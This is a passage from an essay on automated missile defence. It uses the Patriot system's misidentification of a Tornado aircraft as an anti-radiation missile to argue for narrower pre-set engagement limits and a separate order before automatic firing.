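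For missile defence, limits set in advance are enough if they are narrow and well tested, because no one has a duty to consider the target's life when the target is a missile. But an interceptor can still kill people if the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as happened to White and the Tornado's crew. Tighter settings would have helped them more than another person at the console. The Patriot could have used a definition of anti-radiation missiles based on those Iraq possessed, and aircraft returning to base could have had protected routes. Automatic mode could have required a separate, deliberate order, so that making a launcher ready did not also authorise it to fire.
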